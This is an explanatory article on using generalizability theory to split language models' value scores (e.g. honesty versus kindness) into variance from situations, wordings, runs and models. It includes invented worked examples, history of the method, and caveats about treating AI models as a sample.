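# Splitting AI value scores into their sources of variance: generalizability theory and the number of situations a conclusion needs

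## Why one value score from a language model is hard to interpret

A value score summarises how strongly a language model's answers favour some value or position, such as honesty over kindness or individual liberty over public order. Developers and researchers use these scores to compare models and to see what training has changed. The score depends on the model, but also on the case the tester chose, its phrasing, the language and other choices that another tester could reasonably have made differently. Testers can use generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics from the 1960s and early 1970s, to estimate how much each choice affects the score and then work out how much testing they need before they can trust a conclusion about the model.

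Testers usually get a value score in one of three ways. The oldest is to give the model a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people, have it rate each statement on a scale, and average the ratings. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 small language models, using the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. These measure personality rather than values, but a values questionnaire works the same way.

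In a forced choice, the model must pick one of the given options, and the score is the share of picks that favour the value. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) describes a typical format, in which the model sees a short profile of a respondent and a question, and must answer A or B. Four worked examples come before the question, with the answers B, A, B, A, so that they do not bias the model towards either letter.

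The remaining method is free text, where the model writes advice or an argument in its own words and a person or a second AI model scores it. This is closer to how people use these systems, but the score also depends on the marker, and markers disagree. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* lists that disagreement among the main reasons AI test results shift from one day to the next.

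### One question, asked many ways

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model puts honesty above kindness. The tester writes a prompt in which Maya's brother sang badly at his own wedding and asks her the next morning how it went. The prompt asks whether Maya should tell him the truth or spare his feelings, and the tester gives it to the model 100 times. If the model picks the truth 70 times, its honesty score is 70.

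The morning after the wedding is a *situation*, meaning the concrete case, dilemma or questionnaire item that the tester puts to the model (studies also say scenario or item). The tester could just as well have used another, such as a dying patient who asks a nurse whether his estranged son has telephoned, when the son has not. Honesty and kindness conflict here too, but the stakes are different, and so is the good that the truth could do. A model can recommend candour to Maya and gentle evasion to the nurse without malfunctioning, and many thoughtful people would give the same two answers. The problem arises when a tester poses only one of these cases and reports the result as the model's general stance on honesty.

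A *wording* is one of several phrasings that the tester intends as the same request. "Should Maya tell her brother the truth?" and "Would it be right for Maya to be truthful with her brother?" are two wordings. So are two versions of a questionnaire that differ only in whether letters or numbers mark the options. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for linguists who use language models to grade learners' writing, Kishore (2026) says that a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument. If the tester adds that the truth would ruin the brother's honeymoon, the question describes a new situation, however similar the sentence looks. Deciding exactly where rewording ends takes judgement about the subject matter, which no statistical method can replace.

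*Framing* is the task, speaker or setting in which the tester presents the same choice. Maya might ask the model for advice, or her brother might ask whether she should have told him. The model might also have to draft Maya's reply, or grade another adviser's answer to her. The line between framing and wording is not sharp. As a rough test, two versions differ only in wording if a sensible person who read both would think they had read the same question twice.

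The tester can also put the question in another *language*. A translator cannot guarantee that the two versions are equivalent, since the nearest word for "kind" in Hindi or Arabic may have a broader or narrower meaning than the English one. If the score drops, the cause might be the translation or something the model learned from texts in that language, and the tester cannot tell which from the score alone.

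A *persona* is a character or identity that the tester tells the model to adopt, such as a retired judge or a nineteen-year-old student. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* uses a bare statement of an attribute in one format and a third-person description in another. Testers often assign personas hoping that the answers will change, but they don't want the answers to change because of how the persona description is worded. Schwager and colleagues therefore varied the persona and the wording separately, using five personas and five equivalent phrasings of the persona description.

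The last source of variance is the *run*, one repeated call with identical input. Language models ordinarily choose each next piece of text partly by chance, so the same request can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of chance, and turning it down to zero greatly reduces the variation between runs. This can be falsely reassuring because, as Kishore points out, a low temperature makes repeated calls agree but does not reduce the effect of the wording.

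Combining ten situations, five wordings, four framings, six languages, five personas and ten runs gives 60,000 possible answers from a single model, and a tester might have regarded any of them as a fair observation. A score based on ten situations, each posed once in English with one wording, one framing and one persona, uses ten of those answers.

### Variance, and a single term for error

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. It is the average of the squared distances between each score and that average. Honesty scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 have an average of 70 and a variance of 200, while five scores of 70 have the same average and a variance of zero.

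Statisticians measure spread in squared points, an odd unit, because variances from independent sources add up. If differences between situations alone would give a variance of 160, and differences between wordings alone a variance of 40, the two together would give 200, and situations would account for four fifths of the variance. Unsquared distances from the average do not add in this way, so they cannot be used to calculate each source's share.

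For most of the twentieth century, psychologists and educators who worried about unstable scores relied on classical test theory, which grew out of papers that the English psychologist Charles Spearman published from 1904 onwards. Its central equation has two parts on the right-hand side:

observed score = true score + error

A test-taker's true score is the average they would get over unlimited repetitions of the test, and error is the difference between one observed score and that average. Test developers derived reliability from these definitions. It is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, and for decades they reported it as a single figure for each test.

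The weakness is in the second term, error, which Brennan calls "single" and "undifferentiated" in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*. Suppose that the model with an honesty score of 70 scores 52 when a colleague repeats the test with different dilemmas and new phrasing. Classical theory correctly attributes the gap to error, but this is little help to a tester deciding what to do next, because the size of the error doesn't show whether it comes from the wording or from the choice of dilemmas. If most of it comes from wording, the tester should phrase each dilemma in several ways, since another fifty dilemmas in the same stock phrasing wouldn't fix the problem. If most of it comes from the choice of dilemmas, the tester needs those fifty dilemmas, and rephrasing the old ones would help little.

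What counts as "error" depends on what the tester chose to repeat. *Lee J. Cronbach* (Shavelson, 2009), a memoir of the American psychologist who did most to replace classical test theory, gives an example from human testing. When people take the same test twice, some remember their earlier answers, which makes their scores look consistent. The effect of memory then counts towards the true score, which it would not if they took two different forms of the test. It is easy to make the equivalent mistake with a language model. A tester who sends one request 100 times will see only the variation between runs. Any effect of the wording on the answers is present in all 100 runs, so it becomes part of the "true" score and the test looks very reliable.

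Under the classical approach, a tester can check runs, wordings and situations separately, which is better than a single check. But each check varies one source of error while everything else stays fixed, so together the checks do not account for the whole score. They also miss combined effects, such as a wording that raises the honesty score in family dilemmas and lowers it in medical ones.

### How generalizability theory came about

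The idea that error has several sources is older than generalizability theory. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth published an analysis of university examinations that separated the examiner's error in marking a Latin translation from the error of taking that one translation as representative of what the candidate can do. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, find most of the later theory outlined in his analysis, but no reference to his work in the early literature on test theory. Ronald Fisher's analysis of variance, developed in the 1920s, later supplied the statistical method for dividing the variation in experimental data among its causes.

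Generalizability theory grew out of an unfinished handbook of measurement. Lee Cronbach, already well known for the reliability formula now called Cronbach's alpha, began writing the handbook in 1957 with his colleague Goldine Gleser. They started with the chapter on reliability because they assumed that others had settled the subject. Cronbach later wrote that they "learned humility the hard way", and they never got beyond that chapter.

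*Theory of Generalizability* (Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser, 1963), published in the *British Journal of Statistical Psychology*, recast reliability as the question of how well one can generalise from one observation to the whole universe of observations it stands for. It replaced the true score with the average over all the observations that the investigator would have accepted in its place. The investigator therefore has to say which observations those are.

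*Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) extended the argument to several sources of error at once. Its opening example is a child's score on the Stanford-Binet intelligence test. People interpret the score the same way whether the child took Form L or Form M, whoever gave the test, and whatever day it was. Usually without noticing, they are treating one result as a sample of the results the child could have got with other forms, examiners and days. Someone who reads a model's honesty score as a fact about the model is likewise treating it as a sample of the scores the model could have got with other dilemmas and phrasings.

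The full treatment, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, appeared in 1972 with Harinder Nanda as a fourth author. Cronbach conceded that it "proved indigestible", and the book includes a warning that readers would gain far more from a third reading than from the first two. According to Clauser and colleagues, the theory spread in large part because later authors made it easier to use, above all Robert Brennan, whose 1983 introduction was for many years the usual starting point.

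*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) reports that by 1980 researchers had applied the theory well beyond the classroom, to the behaviour of schizophrenic patients, depth of sleep, dentists' sensitivity towards their patients, and job satisfaction as measured with Spanish and English forms. The best-known practical case came soon afterwards from the US military. Congress wanted to know whether the armed forces' entrance test predicted how well recruits did their jobs, not just their grades in training school. Judges therefore watched mechanics repair jet engines and infantrymen carry out mock attacks, but nobody knew beforehand whether the judges would agree. The analysis estimated the error from judges and tasks separately, which a single error term cannot do. It showed that the judges agreed and that the choice of tasks made scores unstable. In Shavelson's summary, the sensible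 course was therefore to use one well-trained judge and many more tasks.

Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, list more than 300 publications from generalizability theory's first sixty years, on subjects including medical students' clinical work, language examinations and marketing. Computer scientists took it up through research on search engines. Bodoff and Li (2007), in *Test theory for assessing IR test collections*, used test theory to decide whether the builders of a search benchmark should spend their money on more queries or on more people to judge the results. *Test theory for evaluating reliability of IR test collections* then used generalizability theory explicitly.

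Generalizability theory has only recently been applied to language models. In a November 2026 tutorial, Kishore describes this use as only starting. The tutorial treats the models as graders of human work and relies on simulated data. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the scores are meant to distinguish between models, as they did between pupils in earlier uses of the theory. It treats the benchmarks and the software around each model as conditions that could have been different.

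Value scores need this second arrangement, and they raise two questions. The first is how much of a score reflects the model and how much reflects the test conditions. Published studies differ widely on this. The second is how many situations a tester must sample before drawing any conclusion about the model. Extra runs take only computing time, and a new wording takes a few minutes to write. Situations are harder to sample adequately, because honesty and kindness can conflict in endless ways and any test will include only a handful of them.

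## How generalizability theory divides a value score

Before collecting data, the tester has to decide what the scores should distinguish and which test conditions could acceptably vary. In generalizability theory, the rest is arithmetic based on those two decisions, so changing either one can give a very different answer from the same data.

### Deciding what to measure and what may vary

The *object of measurement* is whatever the tester wants the scores to tell apart. In a school exam it is the pupils, and in most value tests it is the models. A researcher who wanted to know which dilemmas draw out the most candour could use the same scores but make the dilemmas the object and treat the models as a source of unwanted variation. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks graded by language models, Anand (2026) points out that earlier uses of the theory in AI testing took the individual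 test item as the object. That is a good way to check the quality of labels, but it doesn't show how well a benchmark separates AI systems, so Anand made the systems the object.

A *facet* is any condition of testing that could acceptably have been different. The example below has three facets: situations, wordings and runs. The tester specifies which conditions would have been acceptable for each facet, and Brennan stresses that another investigator may specify them differently. For marking essays, one investigator might accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English, while another might accept high-school teachers. Similarly, one tester may study honesty among family and friends, while another may also include doctors, journalists and used-car dealers.

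A model's *universe score* is the average score it would get over every condition the tester regards as acceptable. Because the tester chooses these conditions, the same model can have a universe score of 62 for honesty in families and 75 for honesty at work, and both can be correct.

The boundary is hardest to draw for wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires every version of a prompt to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Kishore also keeps the task constant but recommends varying the output format, the order of the instructions and the role the prompt gives the model. Asking for a number inside a sentence instead of a bare number is therefore a new wording under Kishore's rule but a different test under the stricter one. A tester who follows Kishore may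 find more wording variance for that reason alone. Kishore also warns that near-identical paraphrases hide wording variance, and suggests using six to ten paraphrases that two experts have checked.

The tester must also decide what the conclusion should cover. A facet is *random* if the levels in the test stand for a larger set, as when twenty dilemmas represent all the occasions on which honesty and kindness conflict. It is *fixed* if the conclusion covers only the levels in the test. A hospital that will use a model only to answer twelve particular questions from patients can treat situations as fixed. The example treats every facet as random and the models as a random sample from a population of models, though this last assumption is doubtful for AI.

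### The score as a sum of effects

Suppose the tester asks several models to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly Maya should favour the truth over her brother's feelings, and asks similar questions about the nurse and many other dilemmas. The tester gives every model every situation in every wording, so models, situations and wordings are *crossed*. The tester then runs each combination, or cell, several times. These runs are *nested* within the cells, because each run belongs to only one cell and the third run in one cell does not correspond to the third run in another.

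Each rating is the sum of a grand mean and eight effects:

score = μ + m + s + p + ms + mp + sp + msp + run

The grand mean, μ, is the average over all models and all acceptable conditions. The effects of the model, the situation and the wording (or phrasing) are m, s and p. The terms with two or three letters are *interactions*, which are adjustments that the separate effects do not predict, each for a particular combination. Kishore and Anand both use an equation with the same eight effects but different letters.

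All the numbers that follow are invented. The grand mean is 60, and one model scores 70 on Maya's case. This model tends to score higher on honesty than other models, which adds 2. Models as a group favour honesty about weddings, which adds 6, and the wording adds 1. The model favours honesty more in this case than its general tendency would suggest, which adds 4. The wording raises this model's score less than it raises other models' scores (−1), and it raises scores slightly less in this dilemma than in others (−1). The combination of model, situation and wording adds 1, and chance in sampling subtracts 2. Added to the grand mean, these effects give 70. The model's universe score is 62, which is the grand mean plus the model's own effect of 2.

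The tester needs many ratings to estimate how much each of the eight effects varies, because a single rating can't be separated into its effects. These variances are called the *variance components*. They add up to the total variance because the theory treats the effects as varying independently around zero.

| Source | Invented variance | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| m | 4 | Some models favour honesty more than others, on average over all acceptable conditions |
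| s | 20 | Some situations draw higher honesty scores from all models |
| p | 1 | Some wordings raise every model's scores in every situation |
| ms | 12 | A situation moves some models more than others |
| mp | 2 | A wording moves some models more than others |
| sp | 1 | A wording raises scores in some situations and lowers them in others, for all models alike |
| msp | 3 | One model reacts unusually to one wording of one situation |
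| run | 7 | The same input produces different answers, and other causes that the tester did not record also vary |
| Total | 50 | |

The model accounts for 4 of the 50, or 8 per cent. Real figures can be lower. Anand scored 42 AI systems on several sets of questions and found that differences between systems made up only 4.1 to 4.5 per cent of the variance on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, but 19.2 per cent on Arena-Hard. These benchmarks score the quality of answers rather than values, so the comparison is only rough.

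The components s and ms both involve situations, but only ms affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models rate Maya's case at 70 and 66. If the nurse's case lowers both ratings by 15 points, to 55 and 51, the difference between the models is unchanged, and the shift belongs to s. If the nurse's case instead lowers the first model's rating by 17 points and the second's by 5, to 53 and 61, the order reverses. The average fall of 11 points still belongs to s, but the 12-point difference between the two falls belongs to ms. A tester can therefore rank the models well despite very large variance between situations, as long as ms is small.

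An interaction can reverse the order of two models, or only widen or narrow the gap between them. In the invented example, reversals would be common because ms is three times as large as m. If the effects follow bell curves, a single situation would put about one in three pairs of models in the wrong order, even if wording and chance had no influence.

The same distinction applies to wording. A phrase that raises every model's honesty score by five points adds to p and doesn't change the ranking, but one that raises scores more for a particular developer's models adds to mp.

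The run component is an average over models, and some models vary more from run to run than others. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer each of MT-Bench's 80 questions ten times and estimated the variance between answers separately for each model. The variance was 0.27 on a ten-point scale for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, and 0.08 for GPT-5.2.

The variance between runs also depends on the type of answer. If Maya's question allows only two answers, and a model picks the truth 70 per cent of the time, each run scores either 100 or 0. The variance between runs is then 0.7 × 0.3 × 10,000, or 2,100 squared points, even if the model's underlying tendency is stable. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook derives this noise from the probability of each answer and notes that it is largest when the two answers are equally likely. Ratings from 0 to 100 can vary much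 less between runs, which is why the invented figure is only 7.

### Ranking models and judging their level

Some conclusions are only about the order of models, such as the claim that one model favours honesty more than another. Others depend on the level of a score, as when a company might refuse to release any model whose honesty score is below 65. An easy set of dilemmas could make the second kind of conclusion wrong by raising every model's score, but it would not affect the first kind.

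*Absolute error* is the difference between a model's observed score and its universe score. The model that rated Maya's case at 70 has a universe score of 62, so its absolute error is 8. *Relative error* excludes effects that shift all models' scores equally. The wedding and its wording raised all models' ratings by a net 6 points, so this model's relative error is 2.

For a test that averages over S situations, P wordings and R runs in each cell, the variances of the two errors are as follows, where V stands for a variance component:

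relative error variance = V(ms)/S + V(mp)/P + V(msp)/(S × P) + V(run)/(S × P × R)

absolute error variance = relative error variance + V(s)/S + V(p)/P + V(sp)/(S × P)

The terms are divided by the number of draws because averaging over independent draws divides the variance by that number. Each component shrinks only when the tester samples more of the things it depends on, so adding runs reduces only the run term.

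The two coefficients compare these errors with the differences between models that the tester wants to detect:

generalizability coefficient = V(m) / (V(m) + relative error variance)

dependability coefficient = V(m) / (V(m) + absolute error variance)

The generalizability and dependability coefficients both lie between 0 and 1. The generalizability coefficient applies when only the ranking matters, and it is approximately the squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores. The dependability coefficient applies when the level of the scores matters, and it is never higher than the generalizability coefficient.

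With one situation, one wording and one run, the divisors are all 1. The relative error variance in the invented example is 12 + 2 + 3 + 7 = 24, so the generalizability coefficient is 4/(4 + 24), or 0.14. Adding 20, 1 and 1 gives an absolute error variance of 46, so the dependability coefficient is 4/(4 + 46), or 0.08.

The square roots of these variances are easier to picture because they are in points. The models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. A single rating has a standard error of 4.9 points for ranking and 6.8 points for level, much larger than the differences the tester hopes to find. If we again assume bell curves, one rating from each of two randomly chosen models would put them in the right order about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

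Suppose the tester asks the same question in the same words 100 times. The run term falls from 7 to 0.07, and the relative error variance falls from 24 to 17.07. The generalizability coefficient rises only to 0.19, and the test ranks the two models correctly 64 per cent of the time. A million runs would do almost no better, because the remaining 17 comes from the interactions with that situation and that wording, which are the same on every run.

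The same data produce much higher figures, though, if the tester treats the situation or the wording as fixed. The conclusion then applies only to the situations or wordings tested, so interactions between the model and that facet count as real differences between models.

| What the conclusion covers | Variance counted as real differences between models | Coefficient with 1 run | Coefficient with 100 runs |
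|---|---|---|---|
| Other situations, wordings and runs | 4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| The same situation in other wordings and runs | 4 + 12 = 16 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| The same situation and wording in other runs | 4 + 12 + 2 + 3 = 21 | 0.75 | above 0.99 |

The bottom row applies to a tester who checks only whether repeated runs agree. Its figure, above 0.99, describes how consistently the models answer one question about one wedding. The figure for ranking them on honesty in general is 0.19. Kishore found a similar but less extreme pattern in simulated data on AI graders. Agreement between repeated runs of the same grader and prompt was .91 to .94, but the generalizability coefficient for a single rating fell to .74 once other prompts and graders also counted as acceptable.

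An investigator can legitimately treat a facet as fixed if the conclusion covers only the conditions tested. In Brennan's example of a writing test with three essay topics and two markers, treating the topics as fixed raises the coefficient from .74 to .88. The test is no better than before, and the investigator can no longer draw conclusions about how pupils would write on other topics.

### When models do not face the same conditions

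The calculations so far assume a crossed design, which testers don't always have. To cross wordings with situations, they need phrasings general enough to fit every dilemma, such as a standard closing question. Many will prefer to paraphrase each dilemma separately, which nests the wordings within situations. They then cannot separate p from sp, or mp from msp. Brennan's rule is to add the merged components together, so the wording components in the invented example become 2 and 5. The results for a single rating stay the same.

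Nesting situations within models is a bigger problem. This happens whenever someone compares honesty scores from two papers that used different dilemmas. Because no two models are tested on the same situation, the situations no longer shift all the models' scores together, and the effect of an easy set of dilemmas can't be distinguished from a model's honesty. If the wordings differ too, every shift that used to cancel out becomes part of the relative error. Its variance rises from 24 to 46, and the coefficient for ranking falls from 0.14 to 0.08.

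For this reason, a tester who wants to estimate the components should cross everything if possible. Brennan shows that testers can also use the results of a crossed study to predict how a nested test would perform. They can't use a nested study to predict how a crossed test would perform, because its data don't separate the merged components.

### Estimating the components from data

A *generalizability study*, or G-study, estimates the variance components. A *decision study*, or D-study, is a calculation that uses those components to predict how dependable a planned test would be. The single-rating calculations above are a small D-study, and the same formulas apply to larger tests.

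The traditional estimation method uses *expected mean squares*. Suppose the tester runs a G-study with 10 models, 20 situations, 5 wordings and 2 runs in each cell, for a total of 2,000 ratings. Each model's average is then based on 200 ratings. The mean square for models is 200 times the variance of the ten averages.

This mean square would be above zero even if all ten models had the same universe score. Their averages would still differ because of chance between runs, and because these particular situations and wordings happened to suit some models. The tester has to subtract those contributions. Algebra gives the value that each mean square would take on average over many repetitions of the study:

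| Source | Expected mean square | Value with the invented components |
|---|---|---|
| run | V(run) | 7 |
| msp | V(run) + 2V(msp) | 13 |
| ms | V(run) + 2V(msp) + 10V(ms) | 133 |
| mp | V(run) + 2V(msp) + 40V(mp) | 93 |
| m | V(run) + 2V(msp) + 10V(ms) + 40V(mp) + 200V(m) | 1,013 |

Each multiplier is the number of ratings behind an average. For example, each pairing of a model with a situation has ten ratings. The tester substitutes the observed mean squares for the expected ones and works down the table. The run variance is 7, the msp variance is (13 − 7)/2, or 3, and the ms variance is (133 − 13)/10, or 12. For the models, the tester subtracts the ms and mp mean squares. This removes the contribution of msp and run twice, so the tester adds it back once: (1,013 − 133 − 93 + 13)/200 = 4. The tester calculates the s, p and sp components in the same way.

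Mean squares calculated from data vary around their expected values, so the subtraction can produce a negative number. Suppose wording affects all models almost equally, and the mean square for mp is 11 while the one for msp is 13. The estimated variance is then (11 − 13)/40, or −0.05. A variance can't be negative, so researchers usually replace the estimate with zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows this convention and traces it to Brennan and to Cronbach and colleagues.

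Negative variance estimates predate AI testing. *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses* (Smith and Kline, 2025) reanalyzes a 1953 data set on the butterfat produced by 57 cows. It estimates the variance for herds at 4,531 and the variance for the interaction between herds and bulls at −164. In the MT-Bench data of Zhu and colleagues, the variance between repeated answers was zero for both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after they set negative estimates to zero. They caution that this means the variance is negligible beside the residual noise, not that each model always gave the same answer.

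A variance estimate of zero can also come from a technical fault. When Anand first repeated each request, 99.8 per cent of the repeats came back byte-for-byte identical, because the service relaying the requests had stored the earlier replies and resent them. The run variance therefore appeared to be zero. Anand caught the problem only because the study had logged an identifier for every reply.

### What a tester loses by using one run or one wording

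Many testers save money by running each cell only once. They can still estimate most of the components, but they can't separate msp from run. If a model gives an unusually low rating to one wording of the nurse's dilemma, the cause might be a stable quirk of that combination or chance variation in that run, and only a repeat could show which. In the invented example, the tester would see a single leftover variance of 10 instead of separate variances of 3 and 7.

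The tester needs the missing information to decide whether to pay for more runs. If all 10 came from chance, 100 runs of a single cell would raise the generalizability coefficient from 0.14 to 0.22. If all 10 came from the interaction, the extra runs wouldn't raise it at all. The true figure is 0.19, but a tester with one run per cell can't find that out, which is why Anand used three.

Using a single wording causes a similar problem that is easier to miss. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, calls it "the problem of one". With only one wording, the tester can't distinguish a model that favours honesty in general from one that merely reacts well to that wording. The apparent variance between models becomes 4 + 2, or 6, and the coefficient for a single rating appears to be 0.21 instead of 0.14. The tester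 would not see the problem in the output, because a facet with only one level disappears from the analysis.

### Mixed models and missing answers

Most researchers now estimate the components with a *mixed model*, a regression that treats each effect in the score equation as a random draw from a distribution with its own variance. The software searches for the variances that make the observed scores most probable. The usual version of this method is *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML), which corrects for estimating the grand mean from the same data. The statistical language R can fit the model with a single command.

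With complete data, the choice of method makes little difference. In Kishore's simulation, REML and the traditional method agreed to three decimal places. But REML still works when some cells are empty, whereas the subtractions above require every cell to have the same number of ratings. When Kishore deleted 3 per cent of the ratings at random, no component changed by more than .001.

Missing answers in a value test are unlikely to be random, though. A model may refuse to answer exactly the dilemmas where its answer would have been unusual, and REML can't recover those answers.

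REML does not solve the problem of negative estimates either. The software normally keeps each variance at zero or above, so the estimate is zero where the traditional method would give a negative one. *Hierarchical modelling of variance components makes analysis of resolvable incomplete block designs more efficient*, a paper on crop trials, notes that zero estimates are quite likely when there are few blocks or repetitions.

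With either method, an estimate based on only a few levels is very imprecise. Kishore simulated three AI graders and estimated the variance in their average severity at 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports similar imprecision with real models. Its main analysis gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. REML, which could use some cells that the main analysis had to leave out, gave 0.37, with an interval from 0 to 0.89. Both intervals are so wide that the test might rank the models well or be unable to rank them at all.

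### How other methods compare

An *intraclass correlation* is the share of variance that lies between the things the tester is measuring rather than within repeated measurements of the same thing. It shows how consistent results are across one kind of repetition. If the tester repeats a single cell, the intraclass correlation in the invented example is 21/28, or 0.75, the figure given for one run in the bottom row of the earlier table. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, replaced intraclass correlations with generalizability theory because a single correlation can't show whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both. It describes the intraclass correlation as a special case of that theory.

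Cronbach's alpha, the most widely used reliability statistic for questionnaires, measures how consistently the items rank the respondents. NCME's slides show that it equals the generalizability coefficient for a crossed design in which items are the only facet. A researcher who gives several models a values questionnaire once, in one wording, and reports alpha has therefore implicitly done a small generalizability analysis.

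But alpha counts anything that stays the same throughout the session as a real difference between models. In the invented example, alpha would start from the inflated model variance of 6. NCME's slides compare alpha with two older checks, in which people take the same test twice or take two different forms on different days. Of the three, alpha nearly always gives the highest figure and the two-form check the lowest.

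*Item response theory* is a larger departure. The reliability chapter of *Educational Measurement* (2026), a standard handbook, treats it as one of three main frameworks, alongside classical test theory and generalizability theory. The theory predicts each answer from the positions of the respondent and the item on a common scale. In a test of honesty, a model's position would be how strongly it leans towards honesty, and a dilemma's position would be how strongly a model must lean that way to have an even chance of choosing the truth.

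One advantage is that the precision can differ from model to model, whereas a generalizability coefficient is a single figure for the whole group. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook shows how a single figure can mislead when the strongest models answer every item correctly, since the items then provide almost no information about the differences between those models. Similarly, the dilemmas in a value test could be so easy that all the recent models choose honesty every time. The coefficient might still be high because the group also includes older models that don't.

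The other advantage of item response models is diagnosis. *Generalizability Theory and Rasch Measurement* (Linacre, 1993) compares generalizability theory with Rasch models, the simplest family of item response models. A Rasch analysis uses fit statistics to flag individual improbable answers, which become part of the residual variance in a generalizability analysis. According to Kishore, however, a Rasch analysis does not directly predict how dependable a planned test would be for the group as a whole. Language testers have long used generalizability theory to design a test and Rasch analysis to examine its individual markers. An ms variance of 12 shows that the models' order changes between situations, but a tester would need something like a Rasch analysis to find out which dilemmas and which models are responsible.

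## Assumptions that are doubtful when the test-takers are AI models

Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory for pupils, patients and recruits. An investigator can draw many people more or less at random, and their scores usually spread over a reasonable range. AI models are few, several often come from one developer, and they all give the same answer on some dilemmas. The formulas still produce a coefficient from such data, so the tester has to check separately what it means.

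### Shares depend on the levels the tester picks

A variance share looks like a fact about the models, but it also depends on which personas, wordings and situations the tester put into the study. Suppose a tester gives every model two personas equally often. One raises every score by d points and the other lowers it by d, so the persona effects average zero and their variance is

(d² + (−d)²)/2 = d²

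If the models' universe scores have a variance of 1 and nothing else varies, personas account for d²/(1 + d²) of the total variance. Two mild personas with d = 0.2, perhaps a retired judge and a retired teacher, add 0.04 to the variance, or about 4 per cent of the total. Two extreme ones with d = 3, perhaps a habitual liar and a monk sworn to truthfulness, add 9, or 90 per cent. The models' share falls from 96 to 10 per cent, although the models and the differences between them have not changed.

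The persona share also depends on how often extreme personas appear. If one prompt in twenty carries an extreme persona and the rest carry none, the persona variance is 9/20, or 0.45, and the share is 31 per cent.

Many studies report *eta squared*, the share of variance in one data set associated with a factor, given the levels tested. Both 4 and 90 per cent would be correct values, but neither would measure the importance of personas in general.

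The same thing happens with real data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compared direct use of the models with three scaffolds (software wrapped around a model), which changed the average score by −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 percentage points. The scaffold explains only 0.5 per cent of the variance in safety outcomes. If the four conditions are weighted equally, the variance between their average scores is about 8.7 squared percentage points. Without the third scaffold it would be 0.14, about sixty times smaller.

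The simplest fix is to report effects in points as well as shares of variance. A persona that moves scores by 3 points still does so when the tester adds more models or drops another persona. Effects in points can be compared only between studies that use the same scale. A tester who wants a meaningful share has to name a population of personas, such as those that users actually assign, and sample personas in proportion to how often they occur, which few testers know.

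### Whether a few related models can stand for a population

Even the number of test-takers is debatable. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) asked whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary, or a population from which each answer draws a different individual. Variation between runs is error if the model is one individual, but part of what the tester wants to describe if it is a population. Most value tests count each model as one test-taker.

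The theory then treats those models as a random sample. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) finds no clear principles for choosing a representative sample of language models. Testers usually take the well-known models they can afford, and many of these are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models are more likely to make the same mistake if they share a developer or an architecture, or are similar in size. Two Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same answer to 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

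Models from the same family seem to share values as well as errors of fact and judgement. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found systematic differences between developers in how much weight their models gave to moral concerns such as loyalty, though its sample of questions and answers was small.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the information lost when a sample comes in clusters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives it as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. If twelve models come from three developers, four from each, and half the variance in their universe scores lies between developers, the formula gives 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. The twelve models then provide about as much information about the average honesty of the wider population as five independent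 models would.

Twelve independent models would still be a small sample. Didenko and colleagues warn that with 11 to 20 models, a significance test meant to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time can give them 8 to 12 per cent of the time. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) puts the standard error of a rank correlation across fifteen models at about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. Two unrelated value tests could therefore easily show a correlation of 0.3 or -0.3 by chance.

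One response is to treat the models as fixed. A hospital choosing between three models wants to know about those three, and they weren't randomly sampled. The tester can then claim that one named model favours honesty more than another in situations like those in the test, but not that the same test would tell next year's models apart, or that models account for 8 per cent of the variance in value scores generally.

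When the models are the objects of measurement, the model-by-situation interaction (ms) counts as error as long as the situations are random, so treating the models as fixed does not make their ranking more dependable. Treating models as fixed raised the coefficient from .93 to .98 in Kishore's simulation, but there the models were graders and the objects of measurement were learners' texts.

One reason to treat models as random is that many researchers want to draw conclusions about language models in general, which a fixed analysis can't support. A second, practical reason holds even if one doubts that models are random draws. *DEPART* (2026) compared 7 models in 54 languages, or 378 model-language pairings. A separate fixed estimate for each pairing would fit the noise, whereas a random-effects analysis pulls the poorly supported estimates towards zero.

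Whether models are treated as fixed or random sometimes makes little difference. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of memory and hallucination in six models, first treated the models as fixed and then refitted the analysis with them as random. The effects of memory, presentation order and relatedness on hallucination all remained statistically significant. However, the estimate of the variance between models, which is the most important component for a value test, was very imprecise.

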